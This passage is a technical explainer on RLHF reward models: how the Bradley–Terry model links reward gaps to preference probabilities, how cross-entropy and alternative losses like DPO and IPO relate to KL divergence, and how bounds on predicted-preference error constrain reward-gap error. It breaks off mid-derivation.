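# How reward-model error relates to divergence between preference distributions in RLHF

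## What do rewards have to do with predicted preferences?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that people prefer when nobody can write the preference down as a rule. People choose between two responses to the same prompt. A separate network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give each response a single number, its reward. Training then adjusts the language model to produce responses that earn a high reward.

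The rewards a reward model assigns are used in two ways. During the model's training, they are used to predict the probability that people will choose one response over another, and developers can check those predictions against people's actual choices. Later, the rewards become the target of optimisation, but developers can't check them directly because nobody observes a true reward. How far accurate predictions imply accurate rewards is a mathematical question.

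### From comparisons to a policy

A policy assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, so a language model is a policy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), still presents the same stages as the standard pipeline. First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors also ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairs. The researchers then trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on these pairs, which covered about 33,000 prompts, to predict which response the contractor preferred. Finally, the fine-tuned model generated responses, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning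 algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the language model to raise its scores.

That last stage includes a brake. The policy π maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r(x, y) is the learned reward of response y to prompt x, and π_ref is the reference policy, usually the fine-tuned model from which the stage began. The KL term measures how far π has moved from π_ref (the definition comes below), and β sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the main reason for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate. They also write down the policy that solves the problem exactly. It gives response y a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), so that each response keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially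 with its reward.

### The Bradley–Terry model

People's choices are noisy. The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another on only 72.6% of comparisons. A reward model therefore needs a rule that turns rewards into probabilities, and nearly all RLHF work uses the Bradley–Terry model. Take two responses to one prompt and let u be the true reward gap, the true reward of the first minus the true reward of the second. The model assumes that people prefer the first with probability

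p = σ(u), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)).

σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the gap is zero. The reward model assigns a gap v to the same pair and predicts q = σ(v). The gap error is e = v − u.

A gap of 1 gives a preference probability of 0.73, a gap of 2 gives 0.88, and a gap of 6 gives 0.998. The corresponding odds are about 2.7 to 1, 7.4 to 1, and 403 to 1, and each further unit multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. The gap is therefore the logarithm of the odds, u = ln(p/(1 − p)), so the exact choice probability for a pair determines its gap.

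The contractors' agreement rate gives a rough idea of the size of real gaps. If, unrealistically, every pair had the same gap and labellers chose independently, two labellers would agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². An agreement rate of 72.6% would then imply p of about 0.84, or a gap of about 1.6. Real gaps vary, and some will be far larger than this and others close to zero.

The Bradley–Terry model is much older than RLHF. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces it to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess ratings in 1928; Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. The paper collects many arguments that lead to the same formula, including one that assumes odds multiply. If the odds are about 2.7 to 1 for A over B and for B over C, then they must be about 7.4 to 1 for A over C. If this rule holds for every three items, the preferences must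 follow the Bradley–Terry model. People's actual choices may well violate the rule.

Bradley–Terry can also be derived from noise in people's judgments, and this derivation matters more here. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in the 1920s that a person perceives the quality of each item with a random error and picks whichever item seems better at that moment. If the errors follow a bell curve, the result is the Thurstone–Mosteller model. Bradley–Terry results if they instead follow the Gumbel distribution, a skewed curve that arises as the limit of the largest of many independent random quantities. The difference between two Gumbel errors follows a logistic distribution, whose cumulative curve is the sigmoid. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) sets up the RLHF pipeline this way, with one latent utility per annotator and response plus a Gumbel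 disturbance. This is a stylised account of how someone compares two chatbot answers, but the choice between the two noise curves makes little practical difference because, as Hamilton and colleagues note, the fitted models are usually very similar.

### What choices cannot reveal

Suppose three responses to one prompt, A, B and C, have true rewards 2, 1 and 0, and a reward model scores them 9, 7 and 6. Every score is 6 or 7 points too high. Subtracting 6 from each score gives 3, 1 and 0 and leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, because each prediction is σ of the difference between two rewards. The only error that affects the predictions is the extra one unit in A's reward relative to the other two.

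The constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent when their difference depends only on the prompt, r(x, y) − r′(x, y) = f(x). They prove that equivalent rewards give the same preference probabilities and lead to the same optimal policy under the penalised objective. In the exact solution for that policy, adding f(x) to the reward multiplies the weight of every response to prompt x by the same factor, exp(f(x)/β), which cancels when the weights are scaled to sum to one.

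More data would not determine the per-prompt constant, because no amount of preference data can separate two rewards that induce the same preferences (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*). Skalse and colleagues consider this ambiguity harmless if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended use. The per-prompt constant is harmless in RLHF by that test, and researchers fix it in whatever way is convenient. OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's reward so that the contractors' demonstrations scored zero on average. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, require the reward model's parameters to sum to zero.

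Preference data would reveal more if annotators compared a response to one prompt with a response to another, because the two prompts' constants would no longer cancel in the gap. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that such cross-prompt comparisons can improve reward models. Ordinary preference data contain none, and "gap" here always means the gap between two responses to the same prompt.

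Choices also don't determine the unit of reward, and this matters more. Suppose the noise in people's judgements has a scale T, often called a temperature, so that a reward gap u gives a preference probability of σ(u/T). Doubling T has the same effect on choices as halving every gap. In an example from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), doubling T means that annotators label a pair correctly 75% of the time instead of 90%, which is equivalent to reducing the gap from 2.2 to 1.1. An observer who sees only the 75% cannot tell a small difference in quality from a larger one seen through more noise. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes the same point for noise that varies between prompts. In that case, the probabilities identify only the gap divided by the prompt's noise scale, so multiplying both by the same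 factor does not change them.

The usual convention is to set the temperature to 1. Zhu and colleagues mention this in a footnote, and most other work does it without comment. A reward gap of one unit then means that the higher-reward response is preferred at odds of about 2.7 to 1. Reward on this scale measures how consistently people choose one response over another, and it measures the value of a response only to the extent that the noise in their choices is the same everywhere.

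The reward's unit affects the optimal policy, unlike the constant. Halving every reward while keeping β fixed has the same effect as doubling β, which keeps the policy closer to the reference policy. When all prompts share one β, the policy moves less on a prompt where annotators choose erratically than on an equally important one where they choose consistently, because the reward gaps are smaller. The bounds below set the noise scale to 1, and "true reward" means the reward in that unit, up to a constant for each prompt.

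### Three distances between choice distributions

Each pair has a true choice distribution, (p, 1 − p), and a predicted one, (q, 1 − q). With only two outcomes, the usual measures of distance between distributions have simple formulas.

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. For two outcomes, it is |p − q|.

The squared Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the probabilities:

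H² = ½ [(√p − √q)² + (√(1 − p) − √(1 − q))²].

The factor one half keeps it between 0 and 1. Some authors omit this factor, which doubles every value, so a constant from another paper needs checking before use.

The KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the expected logarithm of the ratio between true and predicted probabilities:

KL(p ‖ q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Its unit, with natural logarithms, is the nat. It is zero only when p = q, and it is not symmetric.

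For response A against response B in the example, the true gap is 1 and the learned gap is 2, so p = 0.73 and q = 0.88. Total variation is 0.15. The squared Hellinger distance is 1 − √(0.73 × 0.88) − √(0.27 × 0.12) = 0.0185. The KL divergence is 0.73 ln(0.73/0.88) + 0.27 ln(0.27/0.12) = −0.136 + 0.219 = 0.083 nats. If 0.88 were the truth and 0.73 the prediction, the KL divergence would be 0.067 nats.

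KL divergence is the measure that training controls, through the cross-entropy loss, while total variation is the one that is easy to interpret. Pinsker's inequality connects them:

KL(p ‖ q) ≥ 2(p − q)².

In the example, the right-hand side is 2 × 0.15² = 0.045, which is below 0.083. To prove the inequality for two outcomes, we can hold p fixed and treat the difference KL(p ‖ q) − 2(p − q)² as a function of q. Its derivative is (q − p) · [1/(q(1 − q)) − 4]. The bracket is never negative because q(1 − q) is at most one quarter, so the difference falls as q rises towards p and grows once q has passed it. The minimum is therefore at q = p, where the difference is zero.

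A small KL divergence thus guarantees a small error in probability. If the divergence is 0.02 nats, |p − q| is at most 0.1. But a small error in probability does not guarantee a small KL divergence. Total variation never exceeds 1, while KL divergence grows without limit as the predicted probability q approaches 1 and the true probability p stays fixed below 1. With p = 0.73 and q = 0.999, total variation is 0.27 and KL divergence is 1.28 nats.

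The two measures also treat errors near certainty differently. A prediction of 0.509 where the truth is 0.5 and a prediction of 0.999 where the truth is 0.99 are both wrong by 0.009, so their total variation is the same, but the second error is nearly 90 times as large in KL divergence. Squared Hellinger distance falls between the two measures. It is bounded, like total variation, but gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1. Two standard inequalities, KL ≥ 2H² and |p − q| ≤ √2 · H, relate it to the other measures.

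### Averages over the compared pairs

The results so far concern one pair of responses. A data set contains many pairs, so defining a reward model's overall error requires choosing how to weight them. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) defines the comparison distribution for this purpose. It records how often each prompt and unordered pair of responses occurs in the preference data, regardless of which response won. The order of the responses doesn't affect the averages, because swapping them turns e into −e and p into 1 − p, which leaves the squared gap error and all three distances unchanged.

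The mean squared gap error is then the average of e² under the comparison distribution. Suppose half the comparisons in the example are between A and B, and half between B and C. The gap error is 1 on the first pair and 0 on the second, so the mean squared gap error is 0.5 and the average KL divergence is about 0.04 nats. If only one comparison in ten is between A and B, and the rest are between B and C, the mean squared gap error falls to 0.1 and the average KL divergence to 0.008 nats, even though the rewards are the same. The gap error is also 1 on A and C, but that pair doesn't affect the averages in either case because nobody compared them.

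Most of the responses compared for InstructGPT came from models that had been fine-tuned but not yet trained with reinforcement learning, and some came from later policies. In such data, a response that those models would almost never write has almost no weight in the average over the comparison distribution.

### Two directions

Accurate rewards give accurate predicted preferences. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, which it reaches at a gap of zero, so an error of e in the reward gap changes the predicted probability by at most |e|/4. In the example, a gap error of 1 could have changed the probability by up to 0.25 and actually changed it by 0.15. The bound holds for rewards of any range.

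Developers can test predicted preferences, so in practice they need to know whether the converse holds, that is, whether accurate predictions imply an accurate reward. If the predicted probabilities were exactly right, the reward gaps between compared responses would be too, because the sigmoid is invertible. But predictions are only ever approximately right, and where the reward gap is large, the sigmoid is so flat that a big change in reward barely changes the probability.

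Any bound in this direction therefore needs a limit on the gaps. Rewards in [0, R] have gaps of at most R in absolute value, while rewards in [−S, S] can have gaps of up to 2S. Papers use either interval, sometimes for the reward and sometimes for the gap, and often use the same letter for the limit. In the synthetic experiments of Pukdee and colleagues, true scores lie in [−1, 1], which allows gaps of up to 2 and preference probabilities between 0.12 and 0.88. From here on, R is the largest absolute gap that the true or the learned reward can have, so a paper that assumes rewards in [−S, S] has R = 2S.

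The factor of two matters because it ends up in an exponent. The slope of the sigmoid at a gap t is 1/(2 + exp(t) + exp(−t)), and the bounds depend on its smallest value over the possible gaps. Zhu and colleagues assume a linear reward with feature vectors of length at most L and a weight vector of length at most B, so rewards lie between −LB and LB, and gaps can reach 2LB. Their theorem on rankings split into pairs therefore evaluates the slope at 2LB. Their lemma on plain pairwise comparisons evaluates it at LB, which would be right if L limited the differences between feature vectors rather than the vectors themselves. With LB = 3, the slope is about 1/22 at LB and 1/405 at 2LB.

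## What does the cross-entropy loss measure, and what do other losses measure?

Each comparison in the data records which of two responses one person picked, but not how probable that choice was. The reward model therefore has to learn probabilities from single choices, usually by minimising the cross-entropy loss. The expected loss is exactly the sum of a term for the randomness of people's choices and a term for the error of the model's predictions.

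### The decomposition

Take one pair, where people prefer the first response with probability p and the reward model predicts q. If the annotator picks the first response, the loss is −ln q. If the annotator picks the second, it is −ln(1 − q). The expected loss is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

Now add and subtract the entropy of the label, h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). The terms other than h(p) combine into p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), which is the KL divergence, so

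expected cross-entropy = h(p) + KL(p ‖ q).

Averaging both sides over the comparison distribution gives the same identity for a whole data set. The entropy depends only on how people choose, so no reward model can reduce it. The average KL divergence is the excess cross-entropy, and it is zero only when the predicted probabilities are correct on the compared pairs.

If people prefer a response with probability p = 0.8 and the reward model predicts q = 0.7, the expected loss is 0.526 nats. This is the sum of the entropy (0.500) and the KL divergence (0.026), so about 95% of the loss comes from people's inconsistency and would remain if the prediction were perfect.

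The loss can also be written as ln(1 + exp(v)) − pv, where v is the learned gap. Its slope with respect to v is q − p, so gradient descent raises the gap when the prediction is too low and lowers it when the prediction is too high. Its second derivative is q(1 − q), the slope of the sigmoid, which is small when the gap is large in either direction.

Pukdee and colleagues prove the identity for the usual preference data, triplets of a prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. In their setting, p is the proportion of comparisons between two given responses that the first one wins. The expected loss equals C + Z · (average KL divergence), where C does not depend on the reward model and Z is the normalising constant of the comparison distribution. Z equals 1 unless the data include comparisons of a response with itself.

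Their theorem does not assume that a true reward exists. Even if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the excess cross-entropy still measures how far the predictions are from their choice probabilities. Only the corollary about what training recovers assumes that some reward function reproduces all the choice probabilities and that the reward model can represent it. Under that assumption, minimising the expected loss gives the right probability, and therefore the right reward gap, for almost every compared pair. The corollary does not cover pairs that nobody compared, and if no reward function fits, the minimiser is a compromise that depends on the data.

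Pukdee and colleagues contrast modeling only the choices with modeling the whole triplet, including which responses appear in the data. The loss for a model of the whole triplet would also rise with errors about which responses annotators saw. Cross-entropy on choices has no term for those errors, and how often a pair occurs affects only its weight in the average.

### Why a loss value says little on its own

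A reward model with an expected cross-entropy loss of 0.526 on fresh comparisons could be imperfect or perfect. It has this loss if it predicts 0.7 where the true preference probability is 0.8. It also has about this loss if it predicts perfectly on data where people prefer one response with probability 0.78, because the entropy of that choice is about 0.526. We can't distinguish these cases from the loss alone because the entropy is unknown.

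Comparing losses across data sets can mislead. If p = 0.95 and a model predicts 0.70, its expected loss is 0.40 nats and its KL divergence is 0.20 nats. If p = 0.60 and another model predicts 0.55, its expected loss is 0.68 nats and its KL divergence is 0.005 nats. The first model's divergence is about 40 times larger, and its loss is lower only because people agree more about the responses it was tested on.

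Two reward models can still be compared by their losses on the same data. The entropy cancels, so the difference between their expected losses is exactly the difference between their average KL divergences. A developer can therefore learn which model predicts people's choices better, but not how good the better one is. Since entropy is never negative, the loss is also an upper bound on the KL divergence, but a weak one. When the loss is 0.526, for example, the actual divergence may be 0.026 or zero. A tighter bound requires an estimate of the entropy, which takes further data or assumptions.

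The identity holds for the expected loss on fresh comparisons, but loss on the training data can fall below the entropy. If each pair has a single label, a flexible enough model can fit every label by making every gap very large, and its training loss approaches zero even if people are split 80 to 20. If such a model predicts 0.999 for the response that 80% of people prefer, its expected loss on fresh labels is 1.38, far above the 0.69 it would get by predicting one half everywhere.

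Developers know the floor in one case, a method called preference distillation that *Beyond RLHF* (2025) proposes. They first train a reward model, then train a language model to reproduce the reward model's predicted choice probabilities instead of the annotators' labels. The target probability for each pair is then known, so they can calculate its entropy and subtract it from the loss to get the KL divergence. But this divergence measures how far the language model is from the reward model's predictions, which may be far from people's choices.

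### Losses with other targets

Let ℓ(v) be the loss when the learned gap in favour of the chosen response is v. For a pair with choice probability p, the expected loss is

p · ℓ(v) + (1 − p) · ℓ(−v).

Each loss has its own minimising gap, and the excess above the minimum controls a different kind of error.

A loss on predicted probabilities is called proper if predicting the true probability minimises its expected value. Cross-entropy is proper, but the absolute difference between the label and the predicted probability q is not. When the true probability is 0.8, the expected difference is 0.8 − 0.6q, which is smallest at q = 1, so training on it would turn an 80% preference into a certainty. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) uses "proper" more broadly, for any loss on gaps whose minimising gap is a function of the true probability. If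 that function has an inverse, the minimising gap determines the probability.

| Loss for a chosen response with learned gap v | Minimising gap | Its value at p = 0.8 | What a small excess guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, ln(1 + exp(−v)) | ln(p/(1 − p)) | 1.39 | Small KL(p ‖ q) |
| Squared error on the probability, (1 − σ(v))² | ln(p/(1 − p)) | 1.39 | Small (p − q)² |
| Squared loss on the gap, (v − 1)² | 2p − 1 | 0.60 | v close to 2p − 1 |
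| Exponential, exp(−v) | ½ ln(p/(1 − p)) | 0.69 | Small Hellinger distance, with q = σ(2v) |
| Cross-entropy with 10% label smoothing | Log-odds of 0.1 + 0.8p | 1.05 | Small KL from the smoothed probability to q |
| Hinge, max(0, 1 − v) | 1 or −1, whichever side the majority takes | 1 | Right order on pairs with a clear majority |
| Ranking error, 1 if v < 0 and 0 if v > 0 | Any gap with the right sign | Any positive gap | Right order on pairs with a clear majority |

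Squared error on the probability has the simplest decomposition. The expected loss is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals p(1 − p) + (p − q)². With p = 0.8 and q = 0.7, this is 0.16 + 0.01. The same reward gap minimises this loss and cross-entropy. But a small excess over the minimum is a weaker guarantee that the gap is accurate, because a large error in the gap adds almost nothing to the squared error when p and q are both close to 0 or both close to 1.

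This also slows training. The slope of squared error with respect to the gap is 2(q − p) · q(1 − q), and the last factor is nearly zero at large gaps, so training would hardly correct a model that is confident and wrong. For example, if people prefer a response with probability 0.1 and the learned gap is 6, the slope is 0.90 under cross-entropy and 0.004 under squared error.

Minimizing the exponential loss makes the learned gap v equal to half the log-odds, because setting the derivative of p · exp(−v) + (1 − p) · exp(v) to zero gives exp(2v) = p/(1 − p). Doubling the gap corrects this. Without the correction, the predicted probability would be 0.67 for a response that 80% of people prefer. A more serious drawback is that the loss on a surprising label grows exponentially with the gap. When the annotator chooses the response that the model scores lower by 6, the exponential loss is 403 and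 the cross-entropy loss is 6, so a few careless labels could dominate training.

Label smoothing keeps cross-entropy but replaces the label 1 with, say, 0.9 and the label 0 with 0.1. A unanimous preference then has a target probability of 0.9, so the minimising reward gap cannot exceed ln 9 (about 2.2). This cap also holds for a pair with a single label, where plain cross-entropy has no finite minimiser. However, smoothing shrinks every gap towards zero. Because the amount of smoothing is known, a developer can undo this shrinkage for the exact minimiser by computing p = (q − 0.1)/0.8, where q is the probability implied by the smoothed gap and p is the original preference probability.

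Ranking accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the chosen response has the higher reward. It does not measure the size of the reward gap, so multiplying every reward by 100 leaves it unchanged. It is also limited by how much people disagree. If every pair splits 80 to 20, a perfect reward model matches about 80% of the labels. Pukdee and colleagues show that the learned gap has the right sign, and so ranks the pair correctly, whenever its error is no larger than the true gap. But a model can rank pairs correctly and still get the gaps wrong, so a leaderboard of reward models ranked by accuracy would not show which one has the most accurate rewards.

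### Constant curvature and its price

Several of these losses are also used to train language models without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, rearranges the exact solution of the penalised objective to express the reward in terms of the policy. Each response's reward is β · ln(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The learned gap can therefore be computed from the policy, and DPO minimises cross-entropy on it. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) relates such methods to classification losses. The hinge loss gives a method called SLiC, and the squared loss on the gap gives IPO (identity preference optimisation). No existing method used the exponential loss when the paper appeared.

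IPO is the interesting case for reward error. With a target of 1, its expected loss is p(v − 1)² + (1 − p)(v + 1)². Completing the square gives

[v − (2p − 1)]² + 4p(1 − p).

The excess equals the squared difference between the learned gap and 2p − 1. Its second derivative is 2 at every gap, while that of cross-entropy falls from 0.25 at a gap of zero to 0.0025 at a gap of 6.

Agarwal and colleagues derive a bound from this difference. Let c be a positive lower limit on the second derivative of the loss over the allowed gaps, and let v* be the allowed gap that minimises the expected loss for a pair. The expected loss at any allowed gap v is at least the expected loss at v*, plus the slope at v* times (v − v*), plus (c/2)(v − v*)². The slope term is never negative because v* is the minimiser. Averaging over pairs then shows that if the excess loss is ε, the mean of (v − v*)² is at most 2ε/c.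 The bound requires a form of realisability in which one policy attains v* on every pair.

They then bound the average KL divergence from the benchmark policy π*, which produces the minimising gaps, to the trained policy π:

average KL(π* ‖ π) ≤ √(ε/c) + √(Cε/c) + (exp(R)/2) · (Cε/c).

C measures how well the data cover the responses that π* produces, and R bounds the gaps in log-probability ratios. For cross-entropy, c shrinks exponentially as R grows, which Agarwal and colleagues describe as typical of such analyses. For the squared loss, c is constant, so they recommend that loss.

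Their bound supports the squared loss less strongly than it first appears to, because the factor exp(R) in the last term remains whichever loss is used. This factor can be enormous, since the theorem also assumes that the log-probability of every response is at most R/4 in absolute value. A 30-token summary with an average log-probability of −1 per token requires R to be at least 120.

The squared loss also has a different target. It is minimised when the gap equals 2p − 1, the choice probability p rescaled to run from −1 to 1, so the excess loss is four times the squared error in probability. To obtain the log-odds, a developer would have to convert 2p − 1 back. Because the sigmoid is flat at large gaps, cross-entropy is insensitive to errors in the gap there, and for the same reason this conversion magnifies small errors in 2p − 1. The magnification factor is 1/(2p(1 − p)), which is 2 at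 p = 0.5 and about 200 at a true gap of 6.

Worse, the targets may not fit any reward function. If the three responses A, B and C have true rewards 2, 1 and 0, people following the Bradley–Terry model prefer A to B and B to C with probability 0.731, and A to C with probability 0.881. The squared loss then has targets of 0.462 for the first two reward gaps and 0.762 for the third. The third gap must equal the sum of the first two, but 0.462 + 0.462 is 0.924. If all three pairs are equally common, the best compromise has gaps of 0.408, 0.408 and 0.816. These correspond to probabilities of 0.704, 0.704 and 0.908, so even with unlimited data the model gets every probability wrong, though it still ranks the responses correctly. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that realisability is the assumption most likely to fail here, and that the choice model behind the squared loss is less realistic than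 Bradley–Terry. The squared-loss choice model sets the preference probability to one half plus half the reward gap, which makes sense only for gaps between −1 and 1.

Their experiment nevertheless favours the squared loss. They fine-tuned a T5 language model with 770 million parameters on human-written summaries, then trained it with each loss to write short summaries on the TL;DR data set. They tried three values of β for each loss and reported DPO at β = 0.1, where it did best, and IPO at β = 0.5, though β hardly affected IPO's results. Gemini 1.0 Ultra compared the summaries with those of the initial policy. DPO peaked after about 2,000 training steps and then collapsed, while IPO improved at a similar rate and stayed stable.

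At the end of training, the log-probability gap averaged 73.2 for DPO and 4.7 for IPO. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the curvature at those gaps as 0.00066 for DPO and 2.0 for IPO. Both curvatures are with respect to the gap multiplied by β. On this reward scale, DPO's average gap is 7.3. Under DPO, the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected summaries both fell sharply, and those of rejected summaries fell faster. Replacing π_ref with a uniform policy gave almost the same gaps and curvatures for each loss.

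A reward gap of 7.3 implies that people would prefer one summary 99.93% of the time. Human judgments of summaries are unlikely to be that consistent, so DPO had probably moved far past the minimiser of its expected loss. The collapse is therefore evidence more about training on a fixed set of labels without a limit on the gaps than about the target of cross-entropy. A squared loss has a finite minimiser even for a pair with one label.

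The results in *Beyond RLHF* fit this reading. Its experiments use the same summarisation task with Pythia language models of 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and GPT-4 compares the models' summaries with human ones. One method keeps cross-entropy on the labels but adds an explicit penalty for moving away from the reference policy. DPO's loss has no such explicit penalty. The method's win rates were 49.1% and 59.0% for the two model sizes, compared with 47.3% and 55.6% for DPO, and its KL divergence from the reference policy was less than half of DPO's.

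The paper also compares preference distillation with REBEL, which applies a squared loss to the gap but takes its target from a reward model's gap instead of a fixed number. Preference distillation had win rates of 73.8% and 83.9%, against 71.0% and 82.5% for REBEL. Both differences are larger than the corresponding standard deviations, but each is based on only three runs, and the methods differ in more than their loss. Still, the squared loss showed no advantage here. Preference distillation uses soft targets, so its cross-entropy loss has a finite minimiser on every pair, unlike the loss in the DPO experiment, which used hard labels.

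### Rankings of more than two responses

Annotators often rank several responses at once, as they did for InstructGPT. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry, which is its two-response case, to such rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices in which a person picks the best of all K responses, then the best of those left, and so on. Each time, the probability of picking a response is exp(its reward) divided by the sum of exp(reward) over all responses not yet picked.

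For rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the model ranks A first with probability 0.665 and then B over C with probability 0.731, so the ranking A, B, C has probability 0.486. A reward model can learn from the full ranking by minimising the negative logarithm of this probability. The earlier decomposition still applies. The minimum expected loss is the entropy of the true distribution over rankings, and any loss above that is the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model's.

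InstructGPT's developers instead split each ranking into pairs and applied cross-entropy to every pair, which treats the pairs as separate comparisons although they come from one ranking. The product of the three pair probabilities in the example is 0.471, not 0.486. Independent choices on the three pairs would also form a cycle about 13% of the time, which is impossible in a ranking. With nine responses, the pairs overlap more. 36 independent binary choices could carry up to 36 bits of information, while a ranking of nine responses can carry at most 18.5.

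Splitting a ranking into pairs does not bias the estimated reward gaps. Under the Plackett–Luce model, the probability that one response ranks above another is σ of their reward gap, whatever else is in the list. The pairwise and full-ranking losses therefore have the same minimiser when the Plackett–Luce model is correct and the reward model can represent the true rewards, though they need different amounts of data.

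In 2023, Zhu and colleagues proved that, for linear rewards, both estimates converge to the true parameters at a rate of one over the square root of the number of rankings. The full likelihood is asymptotically more efficient, meaning that its estimates vary less when there are many rankings. However, their finite-sample error bound is worse for the full likelihood, because it grows with K² while the bound for the split version does not. They attribute this to a loose analysis of the full likelihood.

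The full likelihood's extra efficiency depends on a stronger assumption. The expected loss on split pairs depends only on how often each response ranks above each other one, so it has the right minimiser as long as those frequencies follow the Bradley–Terry model. The full likelihood also depends on the probabilities of whole rankings, which it calculates from the Plackett–Luce model. If annotators rank in some other way, perhaps by discarding the worst response first, Plackett–Luce can be wrong about the rankings even where Bradley–Terry is right about every pair. The full-likelihood estimates may then converge to the wrong gaps.

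## How large can the reward error be when the predicted preferences are nearly right?

Cross-entropy training brings the predicted probability q = σ(v) close to the true probability p = σ(u), where v and u are the predicted and true reward gaps. But a developer who plans to optimise the reward cares about the gap error e = v − u. An exact formula for the divergence in terms of u and v gives bounds in both directions.

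### The divergence as a height above a tangent

Let A(t) = ln(1 + exp(t)). Then ln σ(t) = t − A(t) and ln(1 − σ(t)) = −A(t). Substituting these into the definition of KL divergence gives

KL = p · [(u − A(u)) − (v − A(v))] + (1 − p) · [A(v) − A(u)].

The difference A(v) − A(u) appears once with weight p and once with weight 1 − p, so it appears in full. What remains is p(u − v), and therefore

KL(σ(u) ‖ σ(v)) = A(v) − A(u) − σ(u)(v − u).

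The derivative of A is σ, so the tangent line to A at u has height A(u) + σ(u)(v − u) at v. The KL divergence is the height of the curve above that line at v. It can't be negative, because A is convex.

With a true gap of 1 and a learned gap of 2, the formula gives 2.1269 − 1.3133 − 0.7311, or about 0.083 nats, matching the direct calculation in the introduction.

For a single pair, none of this depends on the Bradley–Terry model. The model adds only the requirement that the gaps of different pairs come from one reward function.

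### The two-sided bound

By Taylor's theorem, there is a point ξ between u and v such that

A(v) = A(u) + σ(u)(v − u) + ½σ'(ξ)(v − u)².

The first two terms on the right are the tangent line, so the KL divergence is exactly the third:

KL(p ‖ q) = ½σ'(ξ)e².

The factor σ'(ξ) is the curvature, the slope of the sigmoid at ξ. It is at most 1/4 and falls as the gap moves away from zero in either direction. If u and v both lie between −R and R, then so does ξ, and the curvature there is at least σ'(R). Hence

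½σ'(R)e² ≤ KL(p ‖ q) ≤ e²/8.

The upper bound needs no assumption about the size of the gaps. The lower bound needs both the true and the learned gap to lie within R. It is easier to read with κ = 1/σ'(R) = 2 + exp(R) + exp(−R), which turns it into

e² ≤ 2κ · KL(p ‖ q).

For a true gap of 1 and a learned gap of 2, we can take R = 2. The divergence is 0.083 nats, between the lower bound of 0.052 and the upper bound of 0.125. For a true gap of 6 and a learned gap of 7, the gap error is again 1, but the divergence is only 0.0009 nats, about 90 times smaller. In this second case, people choose the better response 99.75% of the time and the reward model predicts 99.91%, so the error adds very little to the loss.

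The remainder in Taylor's theorem also has an exact form, which we can check by integrating by parts:

KL(p ‖ q) = ∫ (v − s) σ'(s) ds, with s running from u to v.

The weight v − s is largest at the true gap and zero at the learned gap, so the divergence depends mostly on the curvature near the true gap. Swapping the two gaps can therefore change the divergence a great deal.

The upper bound on KL divergence also applies to reward models that learn from numerical scores for individual responses instead of comparisons. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that a small mean squared error in such scores limits the error in the implied preference probabilities. It limits the KL divergence too. A gap error is the difference between two reward errors, so its square is at most twice the sum of their squares. If the mean squared error of the scores is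 0.1, the mean squared gap error is at most 0.4, and by the upper bound the average KL divergence is at most 0.05 nats. The scores must be in the Bradley–Terry unit, and quality ratings from 1 to 5 generally don't meet that condition.

The upper bound also limits how much a label can teach. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, study which pairs annotators should label in order to find the preferred response in every pair with as few labels as possible. Any method must rule out each rival reward function that would reverse a preference, and one label provides, on average, evidence equal to the KL divergence between the true and the rival choice probabilities. Zhao and Jun limit the true gaps but let the rival's gaps take any value. They can do so because KL ≤ e²/8 holds for all gaps, and the 8 reappears as a factor in their theorem. (Their κ with subscript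 B is the smallest curvature itself, the reciprocal of κ here.)

Even a single close pair can require many labels. If the true reward gap is 0.1, people prefer the better response 52.5% of the time, and the divergence from an even split is at most 0.00125 nats. Under the paper's lower bound, a method that must find the right order with 95% probability then needs at least about 1,700 labels on average.

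### Why the gaps need a limit

If the true reward gap is 10 and the learned gap is 100, the gap error is 90, yet the KL divergence is only 0.004 nats. People choose the worse response about 45 times in a million, and the reward model predicts that they almost never will. The penalty is roughly 90 nats each time they do, but this happens so rarely that the average penalty is tiny.

We can turn this into a proof that no bound holds for all gaps. Let the true gap be m and the learned gap 2m, so the gap error is m. Since A(t) = t + ln(1 + exp(−t)), the formula for the divergence becomes

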